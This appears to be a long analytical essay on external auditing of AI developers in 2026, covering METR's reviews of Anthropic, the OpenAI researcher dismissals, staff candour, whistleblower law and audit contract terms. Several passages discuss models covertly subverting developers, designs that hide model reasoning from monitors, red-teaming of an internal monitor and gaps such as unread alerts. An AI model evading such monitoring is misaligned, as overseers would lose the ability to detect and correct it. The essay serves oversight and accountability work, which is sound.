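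The premise holds here in a modest form, because staff explained what the numbers meant and supplied some of the history behind them. They did not reveal, in what METR was able to publish, a serious problem that the company had kept out of its records. If any of them did so in private, Anthropic's redactions could have removed the disclosure, because they covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

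The assessment provides better support for ongoing contact. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion. It had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, so a reviewer who left after two weeks would have published one of the earlier answers.

Anthropic was also changing during METR's review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models in the analysis, one that Anthropic finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. An auditor who visited only in early August would have had data on the first.

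The unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration only slightly. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included the newer unreleased models. These models were more useful for judging whether the acceleration was lasting. Results from the public models could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate, but the unreleased ones made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

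Outsiders had some idea of this before the assessment began. In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagreed. He based the calculation on Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. His figure measures the output of individual researchers, which can double without the models improving twice as fast. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. If so, the private evidence changed the minds of people who already followed the public evidence closely, which suggests that it contained something new.

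### The public and private versions of one report

METR made its sharpest criticism of Anthropic after comparing two documents. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July, and it gave METR a private version as part of the assessment.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged being less sure of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that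 "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public statement was true by its own estimate. It resembles the vague but honest grades in Crawford and Sobel's model, since "less than two" covers everything from a slight speed-up to 1.97, and most readers would have guessed a figure well below Anthropic's own.

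It would be a mistake to treat METR's later estimate of a doubling as proof that Anthropic was wrong in August. Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast the same work would go without AI, whereas METR compared October 2026 with an earlier period and put only about 80% of the speed-up down to AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies its pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1. (The earlier period already included some help from AI, which would push these figures up.)

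The difference matters because Anthropic has tied safety measures to it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public numbers don't support a much firmer conclusion.

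METR found the understatement by comparing the two versions of the report, without any employee having to confide in it. This supports the objection that good records can make interviews unnecessary. But Anthropic shared the private version as part of an assessment that also included months of meetings, and it might not have sent it to a stranger who asked by email.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

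### Whether contact opened the doors

METR had more access to Anthropic in the assessment that ended in October 2026 than in the one that ended in October 2025. In the earlier assessment, METR held only one interview to check the company's answers and could not verify its estimates of computing power. In the later one, it held about 15 interviews and received computing data in many areas. The assessments lasted about ten and eleven weeks, so their length doesn't explain the difference. The change is consistent with contact building trust and trust leading to more disclosure, but several other things changed in the same year.

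One possible explanation for Anthropic's cooperation with METR is public pressure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work with METR started earlier in the year and is separate from the embedded evaluators. If he is right, Amodei's September proposal can't explain why Anthropic invited METR. It could still explain why Anthropic kept sharing data in October, when refusing would have looked hypocritical.

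The question had also changed. An outsider can learn a fair amount about a model's capacity for sabotage by testing the model, but assessing the speed of a company's research requires internal data. METR would therefore have needed more of that data in 2026 even without a prior relationship with Anthropic.

KSL reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as a year ago. But the same fact is awkward for a company whose chief executive has just urged everyone to slow down, and it brings expensive safety commitments closer, so Anthropic did have something to lose by telling METR. It probably had much more to lose by admitting, for example, that nobody reads the alerts at night, so its openness about its speed does not yet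 show that it would disclose a problem of that kind.

METR also got better at asking for information. By 2026 it had used its checklist on more than one developer, knew which surveys to distrust, and had a fair idea of what data Anthropic kept. METR improved through contact with developers, but because it knew more rather than because they trusted it more, and it would keep most of that improvement if it replaced its staff and kept good notes.

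Disclosure to METR increased, but publication decreased. In 2025, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. A year later, it removed most of the key evidence. The two trends may be connected, since showing an auditor more is less risky for a company that controls what the public sees.

Separating these explanations calls for a comparison group of developers that faced the same public pressure in the same months but had less contact with METR. The Frontier Risk Report comes closest to providing one, because four companies went through the same process in the same four weeks. METR knows which of them answered its questions fully and how long it had worked with each. But it avoided inviting comparisons to protect its relationships with the companies, so the public cannot see whether those relationships help.

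METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It could then publish, without naming the companies, the share of its questions that each company answered in each round and how much contact METR had with that company between rounds. With only four companies, the result would be suggestive at best, because the two with the most contact would also be the two most forthcoming one time in six by chance alone.

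## Whether staff can speak freely to auditors

OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but individual employees had to answer METR's questions. A company decides what its staff may tell an auditor, and an engineer who says too much can lose her job even if the company invited the auditor. The fifth premise in the case for scheduled contact is that staff are free to speak, and three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 have cast doubt on it.

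### What speaking costs an employee

Under the reporting rule with advice added, a developer tells the auditor about a problem if *S* − *B* < *q* × *C*. For an engineer, *q* × *C* is close to zero, because nobody is likely to punish her for failing to mention that alerts go unread at night. So she will speak only if *B*, what she gains by speaking, is greater than *S*, which for her is mostly the risk of dismissal.

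Suppose an employee would lose 40 weeks' pay if she were dismissed, and getting night cover is worth one week's pay to her. She will speak as long as she thinks the chance of dismissal is below 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If she would also lose shares, bringing the total to 200 weeks' pay, a 0.5% chance would be enough to silence her. The sums can be large at AI developers. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company.

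### The dismissals at OpenAI

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 they worried about new designs for models that would write down less of their reasoning and so be harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

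Korbak became the main technical contact for METR's investigation, and METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

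*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

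The two sides' accounts, drawn from that report and from KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, differ as follows.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Each broke policies on sensitive information more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext for punishing safety advocacy or work with outsiders |
| Contact with outside organisations | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR; Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to safety organisations |
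| Signal | Not approved, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice, and nobody shared confidential information |
| An executive's email | No objection to Wang's access in itself | Wang says she was told this was the reason, but that she had asked to lose the access and opened a sensitive email by mistake |

Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that he and Greenblatt used Signal. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or whether other employees did the same and kept their jobs.

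An auditor would most want to know how OpenAI treated those other employees. If many people break the rule and OpenAI investigates only the ones who annoy it, the three may have lost their jobs because of their advocacy even if they also broke the rule. It is equally possible that OpenAI treated everyone alike.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with external organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi). They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their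 dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A research leader had already told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

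### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people don't say something they are allowed to say because they fear the consequences. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of a dispute, but frightened employees are unlikely to speak to a newspaper under their own names. Thezvi noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented. They may have been afraid or may not have known what happened.

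There were similar complaints before this case. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on risks. In April 2024, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders.

An engineer could reasonably become more cautious without knowing who is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her company retaliates against people who are candid with auditors, and that if it does, one in ten of them loses their job. Her own risk is then 1%, so she speaks. The company then dismisses its main contact with an auditor and gives no details. She thinks a company that retaliates would do this half the time, and a fair company a tenth of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that hers retaliates is now

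0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36

Her risk is now 3.6%, above the 2.5% at which she stops talking, even though the company is still probably a fair one.

A detailed explanation that outsiders could check would lower her estimate, because a company that retaliates would struggle to produce one. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have good legal reasons for that. But it could publish rules for future contact with auditors without revealing anything about the three researchers.

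The case doesn't show how much information auditors have lost, because nobody has published a count of what OpenAI's staff told them before and after October. Staff may also have moved the same conversations from Signal to official meetings, in which case an auditor would have lost very little.

### Approved contacts and observers

In November OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that.

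OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

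A list of approved contacts assures the people on it that they may speak. If OpenAI had told Korbak in writing which subjects he could discuss with METR and which apps he could use, there would have been much less to argue about afterwards. But the list exposes staff who aren't on it. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI finds out about an unlisted engineer as soon as she tries to have a serious conversation with the auditors. Regular interviews with all staff would keep her from standing out.

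Anthropic has chosen the opposite default, telling employees that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. An engineer who wants to mention the missing night cover only has to check that staff rotas aren't among the exceptions. This should work better for problems that nobody anticipated, because nobody can put the right person on a list in advance. No published evidence compares the two defaults, but METR is due to work at both companies and could count how often employees approach it unprompted.

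Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when there is a dispute over access. An auditor with a similar right could appeal when a company refuses an interview. Naming one engineer in the appeal would draw attention to her, so it would be safer to ask for ten people, including her.

A developer might also want its own staff to observe auditors at work, for the legitimate reason that an auditor with access to source code could copy it. But an observer at an interview lets the company hear what the engineer says and what the auditor suspects. Research on surveys suggests that the observer's power matters. Tourangeau and Yan's (2007) review of studies on sensitive questions found that people admitted to less when a parent was in the room, while a spouse's presence made little difference. An employer's power over staff is more like a parent's. The developer could still protect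 most of its secrets if it had someone watch auditors while they handled code but let them interview staff in private.

### Confidential interviews

An auditor can promise not to reveal who told it something, but this gives staff little protection if it has interviewed only six people. The company will find it harder to guess the source among 200 interviewees, unless only a few of them could have known the information, such as what happened on a night shift that two of them worked.

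The auditor can protect its source better by using what she said only to decide where to look. If an engineer mentions that nobody read the alerts on 3 March, the auditor can ask for the rotas for 12 nights, including that one, and find the gap for itself. This would also satisfy Apollo's agreement, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. But the method won't work when an employee gives an opinion, such as that the alert team is too small, and no record supports it.

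Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) reviewed survey experiments and found that promising confidentiality slightly improved responses to sensitive questions. Survey respondents rarely risk their jobs by answering, but engineers who talk to auditors might. A promise of confidentiality could therefore have a larger effect on engineers, or a smaller one if they don't believe it.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

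California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for making such reports anonymously. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

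However, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, and doesn't mention external auditors. It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may protect someone on the alert team but not the engineer who launched the unmonitored agents. Concerns that the three researchers raised with their own managers might be protected, but messages to METR probably would not be.

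An engineer could go to the attorney general instead, but that is a much bigger step than raising a concern in a meeting. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the attorney general alleged a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An engineer who only wants one more person on the night shift may not want to become a witness in a case like that.

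Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees and let people who suffered retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. It too would protect reports to government, Congress and the employer. Adding accredited auditors to the protected recipients would be a small change to either text, but an important one for scheduled contact.

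The evidence that legal protection alone makes people report is fairly weak. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Rewards seem to help, although health care also differs from other industries in other ways. In 82% of cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties.

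### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach chart. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but their warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such incidents, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

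NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for a pilot who reports a violation within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has no other recent violations. Similar rules would cover an engineer who forgot to connect an agent to the monitor, but not one who disconnected the monitor to finish sooner.

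The system has received over two million reports, but that total doesn't include incidents that went unreported. Denmark is a better comparison because it has figures from before and after a rule change. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers to report incidents, made the reports confidential, and promised not to punish those who filed them. The air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Denmark changed several things at once, so immunity may account for only part of the increase, but a rise that large is hard to explain by chance or a sudden decline in safety.

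Reports would be harder to keep confidential at AI developers than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but if a report describes a monitor that only one company uses, there may be only three engineers who could have written it, even with the name removed. Immunity like the FAA's also wouldn't protect engineers from their employers, whom they mostly fear. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but it can't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot.

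The developer would therefore have to grant the immunity itself. In its contract with the auditor, it could promise not to discipline anyone for what they tell the auditor in good faith, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing and a short list of technical secrets. Employees should be able to enforce that promise themselves, since an auditor that depends on the developer for access may not want to sue on their behalf. An arbitrator whom the developer can't dismiss could decide whether a disclosure fell within the exceptions, and could examine confidential evidence.

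## Terms of access, confidentiality and publication

An immunity clause would protect engineers for what they tell the auditor, but other terms of the contract determine how much of it the auditor can disclose. Because a developer can refuse access in a voluntary audit, the auditor usually has to promise some confidentiality to get it. The auditor may learn more as a result, but the public may have less to check.

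### What confidentiality buys

Under the simple reporting rule, complete secrecy may not change a developer's decision, but a promise that covers only trade secrets can. Suppose a developer's monitor skips half of its agents because the company gave the computing power to research instead. A full account of this gap would show rivals how much computing power the research uses. Telling the auditor costs three weeks of delay, plus two weeks of the developer's lead if the figures get out. The auditor has a 35% chance of finding the gap by itself. (All the numbers are invented.)

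| What the developer can remove from the auditor's report | *S* | *C* | *q* × *C* | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 3.5 | Hides |
| The computing figures | 3 | 10 | 3.5 | Tells |
| Anything, including the gap itself | 1 | 2 | 0.7 | Hides |

Suppose a developer knows that its monitor skips half of its agents, and that repairs would take a week. If the developer can have anything removed from the auditor's report, telling the auditor about the gap leads only to the week of repairs. But the developer also has little to fear from hiding the gap, since an auditor that finds it can't warn anyone. A narrow right to redact the report can therefore lead the developer to disclose more than it would under either full publication or full secrecy. The public would still learn less than the auditor, perhaps only that the monitor skips some agents and not that it skips half of them.

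### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals.

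These fears have some basis. The *Updates* page on the website of METR, an auditor, includes an August notice about two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer that shares secrets with an auditor has to rely on the auditor's defences as well as its own.

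One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be hard for small organisations to staff. If METR has between 21 and 50 staff, a team of six is 12% to 29% of them, and a second such team at another developer would double that share. The rule would also make companies harder to compare, because an evaluator working at two of them would quickly notice differences, such as one having a well-staffed night shift and the other having none.

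Another person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The company and the evaluator can therefore disagree in good faith about the same paragraph.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR two days after the Reuters story. A person familiar with the matter said the company had by then become more open in the negotiations. OpenAI announced its agreements about a month later.

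### Anthropic's terms

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, in which the company says it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

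The exclusion of architecture is an important limitation. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had worried about designs that would make models write down less of their reasoning. If Anthropic were planning such a design, METR's team might not learn of it until there was a model to test, when changing the design would cost much more.

Anthropic describes the arrangement as an exchange. Some facts about its safety work would help attackers, and others, such as figures on computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. So the company gives evaluators deep access, and they share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

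Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for external evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the top tier. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than SecureBio does and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic is also arranging work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

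METR had published its own proposal the day before the announcement. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timeliness matters because the public may otherwise see a report too late to object to a model's release. For example, if an auditor finishes its report three weeks before the release but then spends six weeks arguing with the developer about redactions, the report comes out three weeks after the release.

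### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. The table below draws on the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which thezvi quotes at length. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks it attempts.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
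| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to find and correct faults in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

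OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. The assessment would follow a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities.

None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. So if nobody at OpenAI read the monitor's alerts at night, no assessor would have the clear task of finding out. Apollo comes closest. It will test four claims:

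1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends partly on someone having checked the alerts. If nobody reads them between midnight and eight, the absence of known attempts is much weaker evidence, and Apollo would have good reason to ask about the staff rota. However, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

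### When a remark needs attestation

Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. People misremember and repeat rumours, and even careful researchers can be wrong about their own work. An attestation also turns one engineer's remark into a statement by the company. If the statement proves false, the company has misled the public and can't blame the engineer.

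To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. Suppose an engineer mentions that nobody read the alerts on 3 March. OpenAI selected the employees Apollo can talk to, so when Apollo asks it to confirm this, the company can probably guess who mentioned it. Apollo could make guessing harder by submitting statements in batches. A batch of 30 might include 20 from documents, five from conversations and five that nobody had made but that Apollo wanted to check.

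Opinions are harder to attest to than facts. OpenAI is unlikely to confirm that its alert team is too small, and nobody can prove it from logs. Apollo would do better to ask OpenAI to confirm how many people are on the team and how many alerts they handle, then publish its own view of whether the team is large enough.

Readers may also learn something from a refusal, as they do from silence in Milgrom's model. How much they learn depends on how often OpenAI agrees to other requests. If it attests to 28 of 30 statements, readers will wonder about the other two. If it attests to only five, a refusal reveals very little, because the company seems to refuse almost everything. Apollo should therefore publish the number of requests and refusals, and the subject of each refusal where it can do so without exposing anyone.

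### Whether the pilot meets Altman's pledge

Critics who say the pilot falls short of "employee-like access" mainly cite the limits on Slack access and on talking to staff. Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalls hearing in his last week at OpenAI that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already made the commitment. According to thezvi, all three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from that commitment.

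METR had said in October that independent researchers studying an unreleased model should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for such an assessment.

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it agreed to share material including unreleased models, source code and monitoring records. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, told critics that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, NPR reports. The company describes the agreements as a first phase. It says they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls, according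 to ITPro.

The pilot may well satisfy the accord, but it doesn't meet the September pledge on any ordinary reading of "employee-like", because an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without first checking whether the colleague is on a list. OpenAI could still keep the pledge in a later phase, and the planned second assessment by Transluce, with broader access, would be a step in that direction.

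### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November 2026 report on the pace of Anthropic's research, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. Under its transparency policy, it could also say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The report includes a table of important evidence that shows what METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

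METR could say much less in 2023 under the non-disclosure agreements described in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. A statement about redactions also helps readers compare reports. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Readers could therefore give the evidence in that report more weight than the evidence left in the November report.

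Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. Co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about (ETV Bharat prints his statement in full).

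METR's readers have to take its word on a very important question. METR raised this objection itself, writing that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

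A simplified example shows how much the missing evidence can matter. Suppose two readers both start by thinking there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled. One expects METR to judge such questions correctly 85% of the time, and the other expects 60%. When METR announces that the pace has doubled, the first reader should raise the estimate to

0.3 × 0.85 / (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 71%

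The same calculation takes the second reader only to 39%. Suppose instead that both readers can see the evidence and agree that it is nine times as likely if the pace had doubled as if it hadn't. Both should then arrive at about 79%, whatever they think of METR. When the evidence is redacted, the report mainly persuades readers who already trusted its author.

McCandlish's argument is strongest for technical methods that a rival could copy, and weaker for evidence about whether progress will soon slow down. thezvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was unsure about the bottlenecks, so a second opinion would have been most useful on this part of the report. Anthropic could get one without publishing the analysis, by showing the unredacted version to another outside team and letting that team say whether it agreed.

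The terms for METR's embedded team might have produced a fuller report, since they allow redactions only in predefined categories. These include customer data, privileged legal information and architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If there are no other categories, Anthropic would struggle to justify removing figures on how fast its models are improving. But if the list also covers anything that could help a competitor, the new terms may change very little. Anthropic could clarify this by publishing the full list.

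### Payment, free credits and the next invitation

An auditor may hesitate to use even a strong right to criticise redactions. The Indian experiment in which plants stopped choosing and paying their own auditors raises the question of who pays for audits of AI developers.

Anthropic says an evaluator should be financially and operationally independent of the company it assesses. For example, it should not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, lives on donations, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million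 or more, so this would pay for up to about 70 of them. (Donors can have their own views about AI, of course, and an auditor may want to please them too.)

Developers give METR free access to their models, including free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for use. Companies were already giving it computing credits in 2023. An auditor has to run a developer's models to test them, so free tokens are less of a gift than a benefit unrelated to the work would be. But METR also uses them for research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for itself. It could publish the value of the credits each year and pay for any use beyond the assessments, which it can probably afford with $71 million in funding commitments.

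Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. But Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which even the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes from checking a developer's claims. The conflict of interest would matter much more if OpenAI presented Goodfire's work as an audit.

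Developers choose who assesses them, which can create a conflict of interest even without payment. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after the current review. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes. To avoid this, Anthropic could set the conditions for expanding access and publication rights in advance, such as good security and technically sound work, and let someone outside the company decide whether SecureBio had met them.

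METR has more bargaining power because it doesn't need the developers' fees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that they work with it. If it left one of them and explained why, people would notice, and the company would have trouble finding an equally experienced replacement. But METR would lose the access that makes its work valuable, and it has admitted to setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions in order to protect its relationships. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period, even after a damaging report, would make its threat to speak up more believable.

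## Legal duties to admit auditors and to answer them

Even the best contract depends on a developer agreeing to sign it, and a developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop. Anthropic has reportedly refused to submit a model to the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested some of its earlier models. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but no British law entitles the institute to demand access, so Anthropic alone decided whether the reason was good enough.

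The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it in September 2026. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A statute could give auditors access that a developer can't withdraw. It is less clear whether it could make the developer's staff tell auditors anything useful.

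### Four duties

A law could impose four duties on a developer, and a developer can meet some while failing others. One example is the developer with nobody reading its monitor's alerts at night.

- **Hiring:** it must have an auditor.
- **Access:** it must hand over the staff rota and let the auditor talk to the people on it.
- **Truthful answers:** if the auditor asks whether someone reads the alerts at night, it must not say yes.
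- **Volunteering:** it must mention the missing night cover even if the auditor asked only how accurate the monitor is.

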